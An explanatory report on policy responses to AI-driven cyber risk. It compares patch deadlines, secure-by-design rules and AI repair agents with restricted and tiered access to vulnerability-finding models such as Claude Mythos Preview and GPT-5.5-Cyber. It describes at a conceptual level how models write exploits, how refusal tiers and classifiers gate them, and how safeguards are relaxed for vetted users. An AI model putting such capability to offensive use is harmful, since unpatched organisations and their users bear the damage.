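# Policy responses to AI cyber risk: protecting unpatched systems and restricting models that find new flaws

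## Known flaws, new flaws and the policy each view implies

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw. Artificial intelligence can help attackers by turning a publicly known flaw into an exploit before slow organisations have repaired their systems, and by searching code for flaws that nobody has found yet.

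Specialists disagree about whether known or new flaws matter more. On the mass-exploitation view, AI does most harm by speeding up attacks on known flaws in systems whose owners have not installed the fix. People who hold this view ask for patch deadlines, money for weak defenders and safer code. On the novel-exploit view, most of the harm comes from unknown flaws, and the usual proposals are to hold back the strongest models and let vetted defenders use them first. Many people accept parts of both views.

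### One flaw from discovery to repair

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes what normally happens when a researcher finds a flaw in, for example, a popular web server. The researcher tells the maker privately, with enough detail to show that the flaw exists. The maker confirms it, judges its severity, works out which versions it affects, and writes and tests a fix, called a patch. The maker then releases the patch with an advisory, usually an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public register that gives each flaw a number. Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready, then publishing both together, is called coordinated disclosure.

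Every organisation that runs the server must then find out whether it has an affected version and uses the faulty feature, test the patch alongside its other software, and install it without halting the business.

A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not know of, or that attackers use before a fix exists. Once the flaw is public, it is called an n-day, where n is the number of days since publication, and it remains exploitable on every system that lacks the patch. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given system.

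### The case for helping slow patchers

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) supplies the breach figures that people on this side cite most readily. The American telecommunications company compiles its yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from the records of almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches. Attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches that did not begin with an error or misuse of legitimate access, up from 20% a year earlier. Stolen credentials, previously the most common way in, fell to 13%, partly because Verizon changed how it classifies cases.

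Patching got slower over the same period. The KEV catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the KEV flaws in their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43. That median covers only complete repairs of KEV flaws, not patching in general. The full report, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), attributes the slowdown mostly to volume, as the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to fix, up from 11.

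Verizon does not divide the 31% into known flaws and zero-days, so on its own the figure shows that flaws matter but not which kind. Other figures in the full report bear more directly on the mass-exploitation view. Among KEV flaws with recent attack activity, nearly half came under attack almost every day, and four in five of those had been in the CVE register since before 2024. Verizon also studied 793 malicious users of Anthropic's Claude models and found that they mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. Less than 2.5% of the attack techniques they sought help with were rare. But Verizon acknowledged in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that the breach data end in 2025, before the strongest hacking models appeared.

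Murphy and Stone make the economic argument. They call organisations that run old software, employ few security staff and patch late "trailing-edge". Such organisations are very common, and a British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. In their view, most have escaped the consequences because skilled attackers are scarce, choose lucrative targets and risk arrest. AI weakens all three protections because it does much of the labour, lets less skilled people attack and removes the habits by which investigators recognise a culprit.

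AI also reduces the time it takes to turn an advisory into an exploit. Software makers keep advisories vague so that attackers cannot copy the method, but anyone can compare the old and patched code of open-source software. Murphy and Stone cite a researcher who had GPT-4 read the patches for a remote-login library and produce an attack. They also report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the CVE description and the code's history. These are anecdotes, but the models involved are now old, and newer ones are probably more capable.

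The paper accepts that AI helps defenders by helping makers write fixes, but argues that writing them is rarely the main cause of delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, says makers met its disclosure deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. The delay comes afterwards, when organisations with tangled systems and few staff have to install the fixes. Murphy and Stone argue against waiting to be attacked, even if a company thinks that costs less than prevention, because there would be too few specialists to hire after a wave of attacks, modernisation takes years, and customers and the public bear much of the damage in the meantime.

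Supporters of this view argue that if a company does not pay for the harm a breach causes, the law should make it pay. Victims of data theft should be able to sue, and statute should set a minimum standard of reasonable security. Small firms that cannot afford expertise should get subsidised audits and services. Governments might also invest in defensive technology that requires little effort from each firm.

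The 2017 Equifax breach, the main case study offered by advocates of faster patching, suggests that speed alone is not enough. In March of that year the credit agency learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. Its staff finished patching within days but missed one old application. Attackers entered through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. A patch deadline would have changed little, because Equifax did not know what software it was running.

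*Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, 2026), a post for the security company TrustedSec, restated the view after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. Elze called the model impressive but said that the average ransomware crew does not need it, because stolen passwords, exposed devices and known flaws still work. He argued that the model makes delay more dangerous. He wants faster patching and paid maintenance for critical open-source projects, but he does not expect defenders to win by working faster. Older kinds of attack faded when the underlying technology changed, as when browsers dropped Java and Flash plug-ins.

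That reasoning supports secure by design, the policy that software makers, not users, should bear the main burden of preventing flaws. One way to prevent them is to write software in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rules out a large class of mistakes in how programs handle memory. Verizon found that 89% of organisations had Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) of this class to patch.

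### The case for holding models back

Every remedy discussed so far depends on a patch being available. Until one exists, even the best-run bank is as exposed to a zero-day as a neglected school server, unless another defence blocks the attack. Because nobody can patch an unknown flaw, the novel-exploit view focuses on whether a defender or an attacker finds it first.

Zero-days used to be scarce, which limited the danger. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. Buyers at that price are mostly governments and their suppliers. A model that could produce zero-days cheaply would make that capability available to many more people. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of candidate flaws across major operating systems and browsers.

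Two policies follow from this argument. Under restricted release, a developer offers a model only to organisations it has chosen, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Under trusted access, verified defenders get more capable or less restricted models than the public does, as in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. The argument also assumes that attackers cannot soon get an equally good model elsewhere, because otherwise restriction would give defenders little extra time. It further assumes that the chosen defenders use that time to fix flaws.

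The strongest evidence for this view is the timing of attacks. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security company VulnCheck, which counted 884 vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE entry was published, so even organizations that patch very quickly may have started too late for those flaws.

Yet zero-days seldom turn up in ordinary breach reports, which people on the other side take as a sign that they matter less. Pesoli and colleagues think this is a mistake. Attackers choose the easiest reliable method, so a criminal who can buy a password will not spend months on a zero-day. The best exploits are used by actors and against targets that rarely appear in public statistics, and some never come to light, so breach data are poor evidence about secret intrusions, even though they are good evidence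 about common ones.

The same paper is just as hard on the alarm. A suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw and a reliable exploit are different products with different costs. "Bugonomics" is the authors' name for the study of those costs, and their formula for a repair that maintainers accept is simple enough:

cost per accepted fix = (finding + checking + preparing the repair + maintainers' review) ÷ number of genuine flaws

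AI has reduced the first term the most. In an early-2026 project on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. If an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000. This estimate is illustrative, since nobody published the actual hours. Exploits were harder to produce. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, yielded two crude exploits that worked only in a test browser with security features switched off.

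Pesoli and colleagues therefore reject both extremes. They expect the bottleneck to shift from finding flaws to checking and repairing them, especially in open-source projects with unpaid maintainers. They prefer giving model access to a wide range of verified defenders rather than a small closed group, partly because outsiders cannot measure what a closed model does. They also warn against depending on a few companies, now that models anyone can download are becoming more useful.

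### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when each policy helps. Suppose 1,000 systems have the same flaw, and the number still unpatched halves every 10 days once a fix is out. Each day that one system stays open while attackers have a working exploit counts as one system-day of exposure. If the halving time is h days and the exploit is ready T days after the fix, total exposure is 1,000 × (h ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−T/h) system-days. If attackers had the exploit before the fix, T is zero and each day they had it before the fix adds 1,000 system-days.

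| When attackers have the exploit | Unpatched number halves every | Exposure in system-days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the fix | 10 days | about 1,800 |
| 1 day after the fix | 10 days | about 13,500 |
| 1 day after the fix | 3 days | about 3,400 |
| 60 days before the fix | 10 days | about 74,400 |
| 60 days before the fix | 3 days | about 64,300 |
| 10 days before the fix | 10 days | about 24,400 |
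| 10 days before the fix | 3 days | about 14,300 |

An AI system that brings the exploit forward from day 30 to day 1 multiplies exposure by more than seven. Faster patching then removes 74% of that exposure, which illustrates the mass-exploitation case. If attackers had already used the flaw for 60 days, the same faster patching removes only 14%, whereas finding and fixing the flaw 50 days sooner removes 67%. After that earlier discovery, faster patching removes a larger share of the remaining exposure, 41%.

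With a 10-day halving time, 62% of systems are still open after a week, which fits the 60% to 70% of KEV flaws that Verizon found open seven days after detection in every year from 2022 to 2025. Real patching then falls behind the example, which leaves 14% open by day 28, while the real figure for 2025 was 35%. The 3-day pace would leave only 20% open after a week. No year in Verizon's data comes near that, despite three years of new tools and official pressure, so organisations as a group have not shown they can achieve the 74% gain.

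Exposure is also different from harm. Attackers often save a zero-day for a few chosen targets because each use risks revealing it, but they can use a known exploit against every vulnerable system they find. The 74,400 system-days in the table might therefore mean five victims, and the 13,500 might mean hundreds. Five victims could still be the worse outcome if they run hospitals or power stations. If AI makes zero-days easy to obtain, attackers will also have less reason to use them sparingly.

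A flaw can also move from one category to the other. The US National Security Agency knew for years of a Windows exploit called EternalBlue, which hackers later leaked. The flaw went from a zero-day to an n-day when Microsoft published a patch. Patched systems were immune, but two months later the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, as Murphy and Stone recount.

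Restricted models create more n-days of this kind. When a vetted defender finds a flaw and the maker fixes it, the flaw becomes public and attackers can use the patch to locate it. The patch may also help them find similar flaws. In 2025, days after Microsoft announced a patch for its SharePoint file-sharing software, Chinese state hackers began exploiting a similar flaw that had no fix. Early access for defenders can therefore get zero-days fixed sooner, but it can also add to the patch backlog at organisations that, on Verizon's figures, were already falling behind.

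## Patch deadlines, safer code and AI repair tools up to the end of 2025

The US government set patch deadlines for its own agencies years before AI models became good at finding flaws. CISA sets them through binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow by law. The directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems run by the military and the intelligence services.

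### Deadlines for federal agencies

Under *BOD 19-02*, its 2019 directive, CISA scanned each agency's public internet addresses from outside and reported the flaws it found. The deadline for fixing a flaw ran from the scan that first detected it, even if the agency had not yet heard of it. An agency that missed the deadline had three working days to send back a plan that named the obstacle, any stopgap and an expected completion date. CISA could also take the matter to the agency's leadership. The directive did not cover flaws deeper inside a network.

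CISA's *BOD 22-01*, issued in 2021, created the KEV catalogue because severity scores were a poor guide to which flaws attackers use. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of all published flaws, and they often combined several flaws of moderate severity. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. CISA grants no waivers, so an agency that cannot patch a system in time must isolate it or take it off the network.

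| Directive | Flaws covered | Federal systems covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Rated critical or high | Those reachable from the internet | 15 days if critical, 30 if high |
| 2021 | Listed in the KEV catalogue | All, including those hosted by contractors | Two weeks, or six months if the CVE number predates 2021 |

There is little evidence on compliance. CISA says an earlier directive, issued in 2015 and allowing 30 days to fix critical flaws, substantially reduced overdue repairs, but it gives no figure. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline. The directive did not bind companies, states or cities, although CISA (2021) urged them to follow the catalogue. Verizon's median of 43 days for a full repair,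 measured across many kinds of organisation, is about three times the federal deadline.

The catalogue lists a flaw only after attackers have exploited it, so it fits the mass-exploitation view and does not help the earliest victims. According to CISA's 2021 directive, attackers had used 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. A two-week deadline therefore mainly protects agencies from later attackers. CISA (2026) has since combined both directives into one that sorts flaws by risk.

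### Money for weak defenders

Patch deadlines do little for towns that have no security staff. The main American response to this problem was the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress funded with $1 billion over four years in the 2021 infrastructure law. States had to pass at least 80% of the money on to local governments. The programme's legal authority lapsed on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026.

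On the day the grants lapsed, CISA also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given thousands of state and local bodies free warnings and monitoring. The centre then began charging for membership. Federal support for the defenders who patch most slowly was therefore shrinking while AI was making slow patching more dangerous.

### Fewer flaws at the source

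CISA began its secure-by-design campaign in April 2023 with partner agencies abroad. In May 2024, 68 software companies signed a voluntary pledge to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and the removal of whole classes of flaw. The companies measured their own progress and faced no penalty for falling short. Two of the officials who had led the campaign left CISA in April 2025.

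Memory safety is the best-measured part of the campaign. CISA asked makers of products written in memory-unsafe languages to publish a plan for dealing with memory flaws by the start of 2026. Google's Android team had already reduced such flaws in a very large codebase by writing more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to below 20% in 2025.

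The team did not have to rewrite the old code because memory flaws are concentrated in recent code, and people gradually find and fix those in older code. In 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory flaws per line than its C and C++ code. Part of that gap may reflect which components the team chose to write in Rust, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Preventing flaws reduces both zero-days and n-days, so this measure fits both views. However, it is slow and does not help software whose maker has gone out of business.

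The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, makes some secure-by-design practices compulsory for most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable flaws, supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years, and run a coordinated disclosure policy. Most duties apply from 11 December 2027, and a company that breaks the main ones risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

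The Act's duty to report starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. Unlike the KEV catalogue, this duty applies before a fix exists, so it covers zero-days. When the law was in draft, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter that it would give governments a store of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the governments themselves could use. The final text lets authorities delay passing on a report in some cases, which removes some of that risk.

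### Two AI agents for finding and repairing flaws

In October 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced an AI agent that finds flaws and drafts repairs. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a tool, built on the GPT-5 model, that works on a repository, which holds a project's code and change history.

Aardvark first reads the whole repository and writes a threat model, which describes what the software is meant to protect and how. It then checks every commit, or saved change, against that model and the rest of the code. When someone first connects a project, it also checks past commits. If it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then drafts a patch, which Aardvark scans and a person reviews. OpenAI's tests suggest that about 1.2% of commits introduce a bug, which is a reason to check each one.

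OpenAI reported that its Aardvark tool found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test repositories. The figure does not measure false alarms. In real open-source projects, Aardvark had by then found ten flaws that received CVE numbers.

The tool became Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than half during testing, but it gives no starting rate, so there could still be many. Over 30 days the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside projects and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. Open-source maintainers told OpenAI that they already had too many poor reports. Even if most of those 11,000 findings are genuine, someone has to review the patches, which is the bottleneck Pesoli and colleagues expected. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex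 Security, but gates the scanner* that in July OpenAI published the code of the command-line tool but kept the scanner behind it for approved customers.

Google DeepMind focused more on repair. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini models that uses a debugger, a code browser and program-analysis tools to trace a flaw to its cause. In one case, the crash report pointed to a program writing past the end of a block of memory, but the real mistake was in how the program tracked XML elements while reading a file. A patch at the point of the crash would have left that mistake in place. CodeMender tests each patch, and a second model compares the old and new code to check that nothing else has changed. If a check fails, the agent tries again. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

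In six months, Google's team got 72 security fixes accepted into open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Accepted fixes are better evidence than a count of flaws found, although Google did not say how many patches maintainers rejected.

CodeMender can also rewrite code before anyone has found a flaw in it. The team had it annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler would insert checks on the limits of each block of memory. In 2023 an attacker used an overflow flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner touching anything. According to Popa and Flynn, the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most other overflows in the annotated parts. Such annotations give old C code some of the benefit of a memory-safe language without a full rewrite.

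CodeMender became available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) explain in *Now in preview* that it now builds a working exploit in a sandbox run by the customer to prove that a flaw matters, and that developers must approve each patch. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* that CodeMender was still in preview in November, when Google added stronger isolation for simulated attacks and human checks before the agent runs commands or writes files. An agent that writes exploits to repair software needs such limits because the same exploits would be useful to an attacker.

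### A contest with a known number of flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge provides a better measure than the results from OpenAI and Google, which chose their own tests. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, ran the two-year contest, and seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Teams could earn up to six points for a patch but only two for proving that a flaw existed, and late submissions earned less.

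Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. The models wrote small scripts that produced promising inputs, and the fuzzer then varied those inputs. Even a model's failed attempts gave the fuzzer useful starting points.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

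DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines its cost of about $152 per task as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a bundle linking several of these. One flaw could count several times. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they patched, including both planted and real ones. A single system would cost less per patch, since the seven teams often worked on the same flaw, but it would probably miss more flaws.

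The final was easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the organisers supplied ready-made entry points for testing each program. However, Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had used their systems to find 83 more flaws in over 30 real projects, including Android and Linux. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest. Theori, which came third, had signed up fewer than five of them, which its researcher Tyler Nighswander blamed on red tape and reluctance to adopt new technology.

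Repair tools matter on the novel-exploit view because they can find a zero-day before an attacker does. On the mass-exploitation view, their most useful ability may be testing patches, since infrastructure operators often run customised equipment on which they cannot safely try out a fix. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said that his conversations with operators centre on this. However, no tool described here installs the patch, and Murphy and Stone say most of the delay occurs at installation.

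Theory also gives a reason to expect defenders to gain in the long run. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which both sides search a system for flaws. More searching by both sides at first helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but at high levels it helps the defender, who can eventually find every flaw because a fixed system has a finite number of them. Real software keeps changing, which is an argument for scanning every commit. The model also assumes that defenders invest, which trailing-edge organisations mostly do not.

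### Giving defenders a head start

Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) raised the question of who gets such tools first in *Asymmetry by Design*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in May 2025, before either agent appeared. They proposed "differential access", under which an AI developer decides who may use a hacking-related capability according to how dangerous it is. The developer would promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, especially among important defenders. It would distribute medium-risk ones under controls, giving some defenders access before others. It would deny access to high-risk ones by default, but make exceptions for a few carefully vetted defenders so that they could prepare for attackers getting similar capabilities.

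Open access serves the mass-exploitation view, since a school or a small hospital gains most from tools that anyone may use, while strict limits on access serve the novel-exploit view. Google later divided access to CodeMender along these lines. Cloud customers can use it with ordinary Gemini models, but only a small set of governments and trusted partners get the version with a model tuned for security work.

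The proposal depends on the favoured defenders being able to use what they receive. A 2026 Lawfare article by the same authors objected that neither Anthropic's access for a small group of partners nor OpenAI's broader Trusted Access for Cyber included a concrete plan for using the models to protect the organisations that most need protection.

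## Restricted models and access for vetted defenders, February to May 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried forms of differential access in early 2026. OpenAI had its models refuse fewer requests from users who verified their identity, while Anthropic limited its strongest model to organisations it chose.

### OpenAI checks the user

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from the code's owner or from someone planning to break in. Refusing such requests obstructs defenders, but fulfilling them may help attackers. OpenAI therefore decided to check who was asking. It expected other companies to release models with similar abilities soon, including some that anyone could download, and wanted defenders to have its tools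 first. It also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

The developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that individuals send a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. Company teams apply through an OpenAI representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026).

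In April OpenAI set out to give trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for users who pass further checks. The model refuses less often and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names early participants, including Cisco, Cloudflare and several large banks.

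By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with requests about a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites.

| Level | Who gets it | What the model does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Refuses to write an exploit, but offers a scanner for affected versions |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but will not attack a live address |
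| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group under stricter checks | Writes a tool for attacking a live address and tries it on a local server |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Restricting the top access level therefore limited who could get help with requests GPT-5.5 would refuse, more than it limited who could use a more skilled model.

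Automated classifiers look for signs of misuse. Verified users still may not steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems. A stolen account would give a criminal the owner's privileges, so from June OpenAI required phishing-resistant logins for individuals using the most permissive models. It may also limit the use of these models when no record of requests is kept, because it could then see little of what the user was doing.

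### Anthropic chooses the organisation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, whose web page lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups working on open-source security.

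About 150 more organisations joined Project Glasswing in June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure would cause widespread damage, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

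Partners use the model to defend their own software and open-source code. *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of the model's safety documentation, notes that classifiers monitor these partners for misuse but do not block their requests. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on choosing trustworthy partners. Other security professionals could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access to its public models with certain safeguards removed. In October, Anthropic expanded vetted teams' access to models with reduced safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

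Anthropic withheld the model mainly because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but which became a standard defensive tool. The Anthropic team expects defenders to benefit most in the long run, but attackers could gain more in the short run if laboratories release models carelessly.

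### How large the jump was

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two exploits, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This supports the worry that such a model would let unskilled people mount advanced attacks.

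The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When another computer acknowledged a range of data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so far away that the arithmetic overflowed, which made the system delete the only entry in a list, try to add to that list, and crash. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

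The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. No earlier model had completed the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so the result applies to weakly defended systems.

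Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. In May, disclosures of serious flaws by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that other AI scanners had reportedly already checked. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may be fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity, since a model that can write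 an exploit can check whether a flaw is real.

The best-documented advance is in writing exploits, which also works on published flaws. Anthropic's restriction is therefore relevant to both views, although it looks like a policy against zero-days. For the same reason, Epoch AI expects that wide release of such abilities would force everyone to patch much faster.

### Firms with access compared with firms without it

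Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured what happened next. He compared 13 firms that had access, the launch partners and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. For each firm he counted the flaws published each month from October 2025 to September 2026, and estimated:

log(1 + flaws published) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

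The firm effect accounts for some firms always publishing more than others, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all firms. β measures how much more the count grew at firms with access than at firms without it. The method assumes that, without Glasswing, the counts in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate.

Mosk estimates that access to the model increased the number of flaws a firm published by about 120% (β = 0.784). The average firm with access had published 29 flaws a month, and access added about 36 more. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32, which is the most direct sign that the model was responsible. Repeating the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect.

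The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The increase was only about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, although that comparison had to stop in May, before some of them may have gained access. Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Allowing for a separate change from February lowers Mosk's estimate for Mythos Preview to about 63%. That adjustment may be too large, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

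Fixing did not slow down. Using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers, Mosk ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still shipped fixes in a median of one day. However, these records cover only flaws that makers have fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while the extra disclosures came to roughly 470 a month, so there could be a large backlog that the records don't show.

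Outside researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than before, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Some of the fall may continue an earlier trend, but the researchers' shift to other code probably gave firms outside Glasswing part of the benefit.

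Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after, the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk measured the change in number against the large non-Chinese firms because too few Chinese flaws were exploited for a reliable estimate.

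The share fell because the number of published flaws grew. Suppose a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two of them, a share of 2%. An AI model then finds 200 more that no attacker knew about, and the firm publishes those too. If attackers still use only the same two, the share drops to 0.7% even though no attacks have been prevented.

The share of flaws already under attack when published, known as zero-days, fell by about 70%, for much the same reason. Makers learn of many zero-days because someone catches an attack, while flaws found by scanning code are usually not in use by attackers. If Glasswing were preventing attacks, the number of zero-days should have fallen. It did not, but the 13 firms have only about four a month, and before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used by September. Mosk's margins of error for flaws exploited within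 three months range from about two thirds fewer to 40% more. The study does not show that Glasswing prevented attacks, though such an effect may still appear.

The same numbers show no visible rise in attacks, which is somewhat reassuring because publishing many more flaws could have given attackers many more n-days to use. Public exploit code did rise with disclosures when compared with the large non-Chinese firms. But Mosk looked only three months ahead, and Verizon's figures show that attackers still use flaws that are years old. He also could not see whether users had installed the fixes, so his results cover only how makers repaired their software, and the machines in use may be no safer.

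### Objections to choosing who gets access

A small hospital cannot join Glasswing and may have nobody qualified to apply to OpenAI. As supporters of restriction can point out, the hospital benefits when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product it uses, but only once it installs the repair. OpenAI's scheme reaches more people than Glasswing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell scanning tools built on their public models, but someone still has to run them. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had been offered its strongest model by then. The objection that these schemes leave out weak defenders seems largely right, and neither scheme was a substitute for helping those defenders directly.

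People also object to a private company choosing whom to protect. OpenAI said in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers identity checks and objective criteria, but it also picks the partners for its most permissive model. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control because it leaves Chinese and Russian firms with weaker tools. That can hurt people elsewhere, because criminals hijack routers and cameras made by Chinese firms and link them into networks.

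One reason for the exclusion is that Chinese law requires makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days, so sharing the model could give the Chinese state early notice of unpatched flaws. Another is that any limited release requires someone to choose who gets access. Willison, who was not given access, found the security risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic lost sole control of the choice in June, when the US government issued an executive order on early access to top models and forced the company to withdraw two of them.

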